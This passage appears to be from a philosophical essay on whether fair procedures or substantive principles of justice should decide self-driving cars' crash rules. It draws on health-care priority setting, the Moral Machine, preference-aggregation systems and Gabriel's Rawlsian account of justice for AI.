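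Parts of the problem fit the imperfect kind. The British liver formula predicted that a tumour would lengthen a patient's life on the waiting list. This was implausible whatever anyone thought about fairness, and a committee eventually noticed the consequences. Estimates of harm in a crash can be wrong in the same way. Good procedures make such errors less likely, and outsiders can check the results.

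The defence of structural ethics works only if choosing the rule is a case of pure procedural justice, in which a fair process makes its result just. A coin toss can settle which team starts a game because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, neither team has a claim of justice to start. But the pedestrian and the cyclist have claims to safety before anyone designs a procedure. Charlton and DiStefano (2024), in *The ethical canary*, raise the same objection to purely procedural accounts of health care. They argue that some ways of sharing out treatment are morally better than others, so a fair procedure doesn't by itself show that a decision is justified.

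An intermediate position is more promising. Daniels's approach doesn't fit neatly into any of Rawls's three kinds of procedural justice, and Rid (2009), in *Justice and procedure*, suggests calling it "constrained pure procedural justice". One natural way to apply the idea is to use principles of justice to exclude some rules and a fair process to choose among the rest. Even a flawless committee process couldn't make it just to protect premium subscribers first. But if justice permits both A and B, a fair vote for either might be all that justice requires.

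Whether both options belong in the range open to a vote depends on how safety should be distributed. Someone who thinks the pedestrian's objection to A is decisive would exclude A before the vote. The procedure also can't decide how wide the range is unless a further procedure decides that, and the further procedure would face the same problem.

### The four conditions

Daniels developed his account of fair process, accountability for reasonableness, with James Sabin. Badano (2017), in *If You’re a Rawlsian, How Come You’re So Close to Utilitarianism*, sets out its four conditions:

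1. Publicity: decision-makers state their decisions and reasons openly.
2. Relevance: the reasons are ones that people who want to justify the allocation to each other can accept as relevant to meeting varied needs with limited money.
3. Revision and appeals: people can challenge decisions and get them changed.
4. Enforcement: someone makes sure that decision-makers meet the other three conditions.

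Badano reports that the NHS, the Mexican government and the World Health Organization have all used the framework. *Evaluating healthcare priority setting at the meso level*, a review of research on how health organisations set priorities, found it in 12 of 16 studies that evaluated the process. Eleven of the 16 used only procedural tests, so an organisation with unfair results could have scored highly.

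A carmaker could meet all four conditions with either maximin or the total-harm rule. It could defend maximin by arguing that nobody should bear a much greater danger than necessary, or the total-harm rule by arguing that fewer injuries are better than more. Both reasons are plainly relevant. Accountability for reasonableness demands more than ordinary transparency, but both rules satisfy it equally well.

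Daniels doesn't expect the process to produce consensus. In *Just health*, a reply to critics of his book of that name, he accepts that people may have to vote, and says that whether they need a simple majority or a larger one is a detail that may depend on the institution. He and Sabin have reservations about relying on votes alone and want deliberation to focus on reasons that even the losers will agree are relevant.

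His appeals condition is also hard to reconcile with the idea that the process alone makes an allocation fair. He notes that two committees on new medical technologies, one for cancer and one for heart disease, improved their decisions by revising them to be more sensitive to differences between patients. To call a revised decision an improvement, he needs some standard other than the fact that a committee made it. A defender can reply that appeals only correct mistakes in applying the agreed reasons. But then, as with the liver scheme, appeals can't resolve an objection to the rule itself.

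### What makes a reason relevant

Critics concentrate on the second condition, because deciding which reasons are relevant seems to require the substantive principles that the process was supposed to replace. Charlton and DiStefano note, for example, that some critics object to the framework's exclusion of reasons based on religious faith. These critics argue that the exclusion already reflects a view about what may count, and that nobody can justify this view independently.

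Badano mainly objects that the condition excludes too little. Britain's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) endorses the framework when it decides which treatments the NHS should fund. It starts from cost-effectiveness, usually the cost of adding one year of life in good health. When a treatment does poorly by that measure, NICE's committees can also consider how severe the disease is, whether patients are near the end of life, whether they are children or disadvantaged, how innovative the drug is and how strongly interested groups support it. All of these have some relevance to spending money well, but the condition doesn't specify how much each should count.

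Committees therefore weigh the reasons by intuition, which they can't fully explain to others. Badano argues that this lets powerful interests hide their influence on decisions, and uses the breast cancer drug Herceptin as an example. In 2005, newspapers, campaigners and ministers pressed local health bodies to fund the drug for early-stage cancer before regulators had the evidence to judge its safety for that use. One body refused to bypass the licensing process, but reversed its decision after the health secretary met its staff.

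Badano accepts that publicity helps, since no official would openly give fear of the minister as a reason. But an official who gave way to that fear could still publish a respectable reason and say that it seemed the weightiest on balance. A carmaker could likewise announce that, after careful reflection, it had given passenger safety heavy weight. Outsiders could not tell whether it had reflected on ethics or on sales.

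As a remedy, he suggests requiring reasons that everyone committed to finding shared terms could accept, not merely recognise as relevant. Since some people will lose whatever happens, decision-makers would use pairwise comparison, which favours B over A in the crash. The stricter condition settles the choice only because it contains a distributive theory close to Scanlon's. Anyone who thinks A's lower total should count would reject the condition as unfair to their view.

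So a loose relevance condition leaves the choice open, and a strict one determines it. Defenders reply that this isn't a problem because they never meant the process to replace principles of justice. Badano (2018) gives this reply to another critic, William Smith, in *Substance in procedures for healthcare resource allocation*, though Badano himself had criticised the relevance condition a year earlier. Daniels begins with a principle of fair equality of opportunity, which requires health care for everybody, largely regardless of ability to pay. Procedures then govern narrower questions that the principle is too general to answer. They apply mainly to the unelected administrators who make most of these decisions.

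This reply defends Daniels well, but it doesn't help someone who hopes to do without distributive principles, because his process operates within limits that a theory of justice has set. Porter and colleagues similarly fix a principle about who bears risk before the affected people deliberate.

The disagreement that motivates the defence may also be narrower than it appears. *Ethical priority setting for universal health coverage* describes growing agreement on three criteria for health care: cost-effectiveness, priority to the worse off and protection from ruinous bills. This agreement rules out many options, but it doesn't settle how to trade cost-effectiveness against priority to the worse off, which is roughly what divides supporters of A from supporters of B.

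In *A Justice-Led Approach to AI Innovation*, published by Issues in Science and Technology in 2024, the philosopher Alex John London argues that people with very different ideas of a good life share an interest in being free to form a plan of life and pursue it. He thinks this interest supports treating them as moral equals, and that public institutions can use it to decide which inequalities to correct. It is a strong reason to object to cars that fail to detect wheelchairs. But the pedestrian and the cyclist both need to be alive and well to pursue any plan, so their equal status doesn't determine which of them should face the greater danger.

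### Making a decision legitimate and making it right

"Settling" a dispute can mean making a decision that people ought to respect, or finding the correct answer. Someone who loses an election usually has a duty to obey the new government's laws, but not to agree with them. If Parliament chose the total-harm rule after a fair debate, the pedestrian might have to accept that cars may use it, but she might still be right that it treats her unfairly.

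Langvatn (2016), in *Legitimate, but unjust. Just, but illegitimate*, finds in Rawls's later work that unjust rules can be legitimate and that rules that seem more just to us can be illegitimate. A carmaker that secretly installed maximin after Parliament had chosen the total-harm rule might treat people more fairly, but it would have no right to overrule Parliament's decision.

Voorhoeve, Dale and Gopinathan distinguish two senses of legitimacy in *Response to Critics of Open and Inclusive*. An authority has normative legitimacy if it is morally justified in making demands, and descriptive legitimacy if people in fact accept those demands. A company could gain acceptance through good advertising, but this wouldn't give it any authority over the people its cars endanger.

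People who helped write a 2023 World Bank report on fair ways to make decisions about health funding have defended it against the philosopher Dan Hausman. He objected that fair procedures matter only if they lead to fairer distributions, or if principles of fair distribution leave the details open. They answer that people whose health and money are at stake are owed a justification and a say, even when officials already know the best policy. They add that officials have less arbitrary power over everyone else when they must give impersonal reasons and answer to the public.

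One of the report's case studies is a 2017 Ukrainian law that created a tax-funded package of health care for the whole population. Experts widely regarded its principles as fair, but the reformers were in a hurry and hardly discussed them with doctors or with people who preferred contribution-based insurance. Several experts think this is why resistance was so strong, and one of the minister's lead advisers later said that ignoring the disagreements had made the backlash much worse.

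Thailand's officials instead held an open process before deciding whether to cover drugs that prevent HIV infection, even though their published criteria already clearly required coverage. People surveyed afterwards thought the process had contributed to public trust. The two cases differ in too many other ways to show how much procedure matters, but it is easy to believe that people resent even a good rule if nobody consulted them.

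The best part of the case for structural ethics is that a car company needs some public authority behind its rule, however wise the rule is. The company has no electoral mandate, and the people its cars put at risk haven't agreed to its terms of service. But this argument supports a fair process in addition to a good rule. According to Badano, defenders of fair process generally accept that a vastly unjust policy can't be legitimate, so even legitimacy depends partly on how a policy distributes benefits and burdens.

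Charlton and DiStefano also propose testing whether an organisation's stated principles and its decisions in particular cases fit together. A carmaker would fail if it announced that everybody's safety counts equally but its software broke every tie against whoever was nearest the kerb. Persistent conflict of this kind is a warning that something is wrong. Passing is weaker evidence that all is well because, as they acknowledge, a company can be consistent and still treat people badly.

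### Rules drawn from public judgement

Some researchers have tried to get both legitimacy and a definite rule by asking people what the system should do. The largest attempt was the Moral Machine, a website that showed visitors two possible outcomes of an unavoidable crash and asked which one a self-driving car should choose. The scenarios varied nine factors, including the number of people at risk, their age, sex and social status, and whether they were crossing legally. Edmond Awad and colleagues reported the results in 2018, after the site had collected about 40 million decisions in ten languages from people in 233 countries and territories. The strongest preferences were for sparing humans over animals, more lives over fewer and the young over the old.

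The participants chose to visit the site, and those who gave details about themselves were disproportionately young men. Preferences also varied between regions, and the preference for sparing the young was weaker in a group of mostly Asian countries. A bigger problem is that each question forced a choice, so someone who thought social status should make no difference could express this only by sparing the rich in some answers and the poor in others.

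*A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (2017) turned part of this data into a decision procedure. The researchers used about 18 million choices by 1.3 million people to estimate how much weight each person gave to each feature of a crash. They averaged those weights into a single model that could predict how the participants would vote on a new crash. They describe the system as a proof of concept and argue that it makes credible decisions when all other options have failed.

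Averaging can give a different answer from a vote. Suppose 60 people lean slightly towards protecting passengers, each with a weight of 1, and 40 lean strongly towards protecting pedestrians, each with a weight of 3. A vote favours passengers by 60 to 40, but the average favours pedestrians, because 40 × 3 is more than 60 × 1. Giving firm opinions more influence may be reasonable, but it is still a decision about how much each person's judgement counts, and the designers made it before any crash occurred.

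Some of the same researchers worked on WeBuildAI, a smaller system with real users. It helped 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh charity, decide which of several hundred organisations should receive each food donation. *Learning Social Welfare Functions* (2024), which reuses data from WeBuildAI, describes models of the preferences of 18 people from among the charity's staff, donors, volunteers and recipient organisations. Each model scored the possible recipients on eight features, such as travel time, local poverty and the number of weeks since the last donation.

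When a donation arrived, the 18 models ranked the organisations on people's behalf, and a voting method combined the rankings. Min Kyung Lee and colleagues, who ran the project, reported in 2019 that participants thought the models represented their beliefs, and that the procedure improved fairness and the distribution of food. This is encouraging evidence for participation, but it comes from a small group who shared a charitable aim and were not competing with one another for their own physical safety.

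A third project concerned kidney exchange, in which patients with willing but incompatible donors swap donors. An algorithm searches for the set of swaps that allows the most transplants, and often several sets tie. In *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*, Freedman, Borg and colleagues (2020) used public opinion to break these ties. They asked 289 people to compare imaginary patients who differed in age, drinking habits and whether they had skin cancer in remission, and estimated a weight for each type of patient from the answers.

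| Patient | Approximate weight |
|---|---|
| Aged 30, drinks rarely, otherwise healthy | 1.00 |
| The same, but with skin cancer in remission | 0.24 |
| The same as the first, but drinks heavily | 0.10 |
| The same as the first, but aged 70 | 0.07 |
| Aged 70, drinks heavily, skin cancer in remission | 0.003 |

The weights predict choices by a simple formula. If two patients have weights *w*₁ and *w*₂, the share of people who would pick the first is

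*w*₁ / (*w*₁ + *w*₂)

People would therefore choose the first patient over the otherwise identical 70-year-old about 93% of the time. That figure measures how widely people agree, not how strong either patient's claim is. If everybody thought the younger patient's claim was only slightly stronger, nearly everybody would choose her, and the older patient's weight would fall almost to zero.

The algorithm then adds up the weights as if they were amounts of moral importance. Suppose one set of swaps would help the first and last patients in the table, and another would help two patients of the second type. The totals are 1.003 and 0.48, so the algorithm picks the first set. The survey asked people to compare one patient with another, so their answers don't show that they would approve of this choice between pairs.

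The researchers also chose to use public opinion only to break ties, so the number of transplants always came first. Many people would agree with that, but it is a controversial view about aggregation, and it affects the results more than the survey does.

Newer projects let participants decide more. *Komitee Equal Shares* (2025) presents a method for dividing a public budget. Citizens first vote online on how much of the money to allocate by individual votes and how much by their assessments of projects' effects in fields such as the environment. They also decide how much weight each field gets. The algorithm builds on an existing method that gives every voter an equal share of the budget to spend on projects they support. With 100 voters and €100,000, 40 voters who want cycle paths can spend up to €40,000 on them, even if the other 60 would rather spend everything on parks.

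This procedure protects minorities well when people can divide the good, but they can't divide a single liver or manoeuvre. If people first vote on the settings, the organisers must still choose which settings appear on the ballot and how to count that vote.

*Scaling Participation in Modular AI Systems* (2026) describes AI systems assembled from models that many different people contribute. The researchers suggest that contributors could govern such a system by letting their models rank the options, as in WeBuildAI, but they ran their experiments centrally and didn't test this. They add that votes could be weighted in proportion to contributions. Such weighting may suit co-owners of a product, but on the road it would give the most votes to whoever supplied the most software and none to a pedestrian who had supplied nothing.

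### How voting rules and participants change the result

Suppose 100 citizens who have read all the arguments rank three rules for cars. The rankings are invented.

| Citizens | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | Total harm | Maximin | Equal harm |
| 35 | Equal harm | Maximin | Total harm |
| 25 | Maximin | Equal harm | Total harm |

If the rule with the most first choices wins, the cars minimise total harm. A run-off eliminates maximin, whose 25 supporters switch to equal harm, and equal harm wins by 60 to 40. WeBuildAI's method, the Borda count, gives two points for a first choice here, one for a second and none for a third. Maximin then wins with 125 points, against 95 for equal harm and 80 for total harm. Every citizen ranks the rules the same way each time, and all three methods are open, simple and in common use.

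Maximin has a good claim to be the best compromise, since it also beats each of the others in a head-to-head vote. But the winner of a Borda count can depend on which other options are on the ballot. Suppose 51 people rank total harm first, maximin second and equal harm last, while 49 rank maximin first, equal harm second and total harm last. If the choice is only between total harm and maximin, total harm wins by 51 to 49. Adding equal harm makes maximin win by 149 points to 102, even though nobody ranks equal harm first and it leaves all three people in the original crash worse off than maximin does.

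The size of the required majority, which Daniels treats as a detail, also matters. In the table, 60 citizens prefer maximin to total harm. If a change requires two-thirds support, a fleet that already minimises total harm will continue to do so, and whoever first programmed it will in effect have decided the matter.

Organisers also affect the result by choosing who takes part. In the overtaking example, passengers who never cycle would be safest if the car left the cyclist 1 metre of room, and people who cycle everywhere would be safest with 2. A panel of the company's customers and a panel of cyclists could therefore follow the same procedure and reach different conclusions. WeBuildAI's participants decided how much each group's vote should count, but someone still had to choose those participants. On average, they gave 46% to the charity's staff, 24% to recipient organisations, 19% to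 volunteers and 11% to donors.

Including more disadvantaged people is an obvious improvement, but it doesn't guarantee a more equal result. McCoy, Dellgren and Emanuel (2025), in *What justifies public engagement in health financing decisions?*, criticise the World Bank's report for assuming it will. An Israeli consultation recruited participants from a random sample, with extra members of minorities and recent immigrants, and divided them into six groups. Four groups supported letting patients pay to choose their doctor in public hospitals, and five supported keeping charges for some services. They recognised that both policies could disadvantage poorer people but wanted to raise money for the health system.

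In Chile, 514 randomly selected people discussed health and pensions for three days. At the start, most supported better access to care for rare diseases. Even after the discussions, fewer than half supported raising payroll taxes to guarantee it, though the mention of taxes may explain much of the difference.

McCoy and colleagues conclude that governments should consult people about what they value, and that a government that wants to put equity first should choose it directly and defend the choice in public. This is sensible advice for carmakers' regulators too. If officials keep consulting until a panel recommends what they already wanted, the consultation gives their rule no extra authority.

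### Why Gabriel asks for both

Gabriel (2022), in *Toward a Theory of Justice for Artificial Intelligence*, rejects the choice between fair procedure and fair distribution. The argument starts from Rawls's view that principles of justice apply to the basic structure of society, meaning the main institutions that assign rights and divide the benefits of cooperation. Rawls held this view because these institutions affect people's lives so deeply, and because without such principles ordinary transactions would gradually produce inequalities that leave some people at the mercy of others. Because software now helps courts decide who gets bail, governments decide who gets welfare and banks decide who gets credit, Gabriel concludes that the same principles apply to that software.

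One of those principles, public justification, builds on Rawls's requirement that people can know and accept the principles that govern them. A company's private aims therefore aren't enough to justify a system, and developers have a duty to test their systems and explain the results in ordinary language. Gabriel also requires fair equality of opportunity and respect for basic liberties, probably including privacy. Finally, a system that affects how an institution distributes benefits and burdens should make the worst-off people as well off as any alternative design could.

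This argument gives structural principles a firmer basis than most guidelines do, because the same theory requires both explanations and fair shares. A welfare agency couldn't excuse an unjust formula by publishing it, or excuse secrecy by pointing to good results. The argument also seems to cover the liver scheme, since a national health service is a major public institution and the scheme's formula affects how long people live.

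It is less clear whether all the principles apply to driverless cars. Gabriel accepts that it is unclear how far the full set extends beyond major social and economic institutions. On this view, other public uses of AI must still be compatible with justice, and may also require public justification. Cars that made poor neighbourhoods more dangerous would probably fail that test.

Even where the principles apply, they don't lead directly to maximin in a crash. Rawls meant his rule about the worst off to govern the general system of laws and institutions, not particular transactions, and the worst-off people in society aren't necessarily the people facing the greatest harm on one road. The pedestrian might be rich and the cyclist poor. Gabriel's theory would require a public justification for choosing A or B and would rule out a traffic system that left the disadvantaged worse off than they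 need be, but regulators would still have to compare the pedestrian's claim with the cyclist's.
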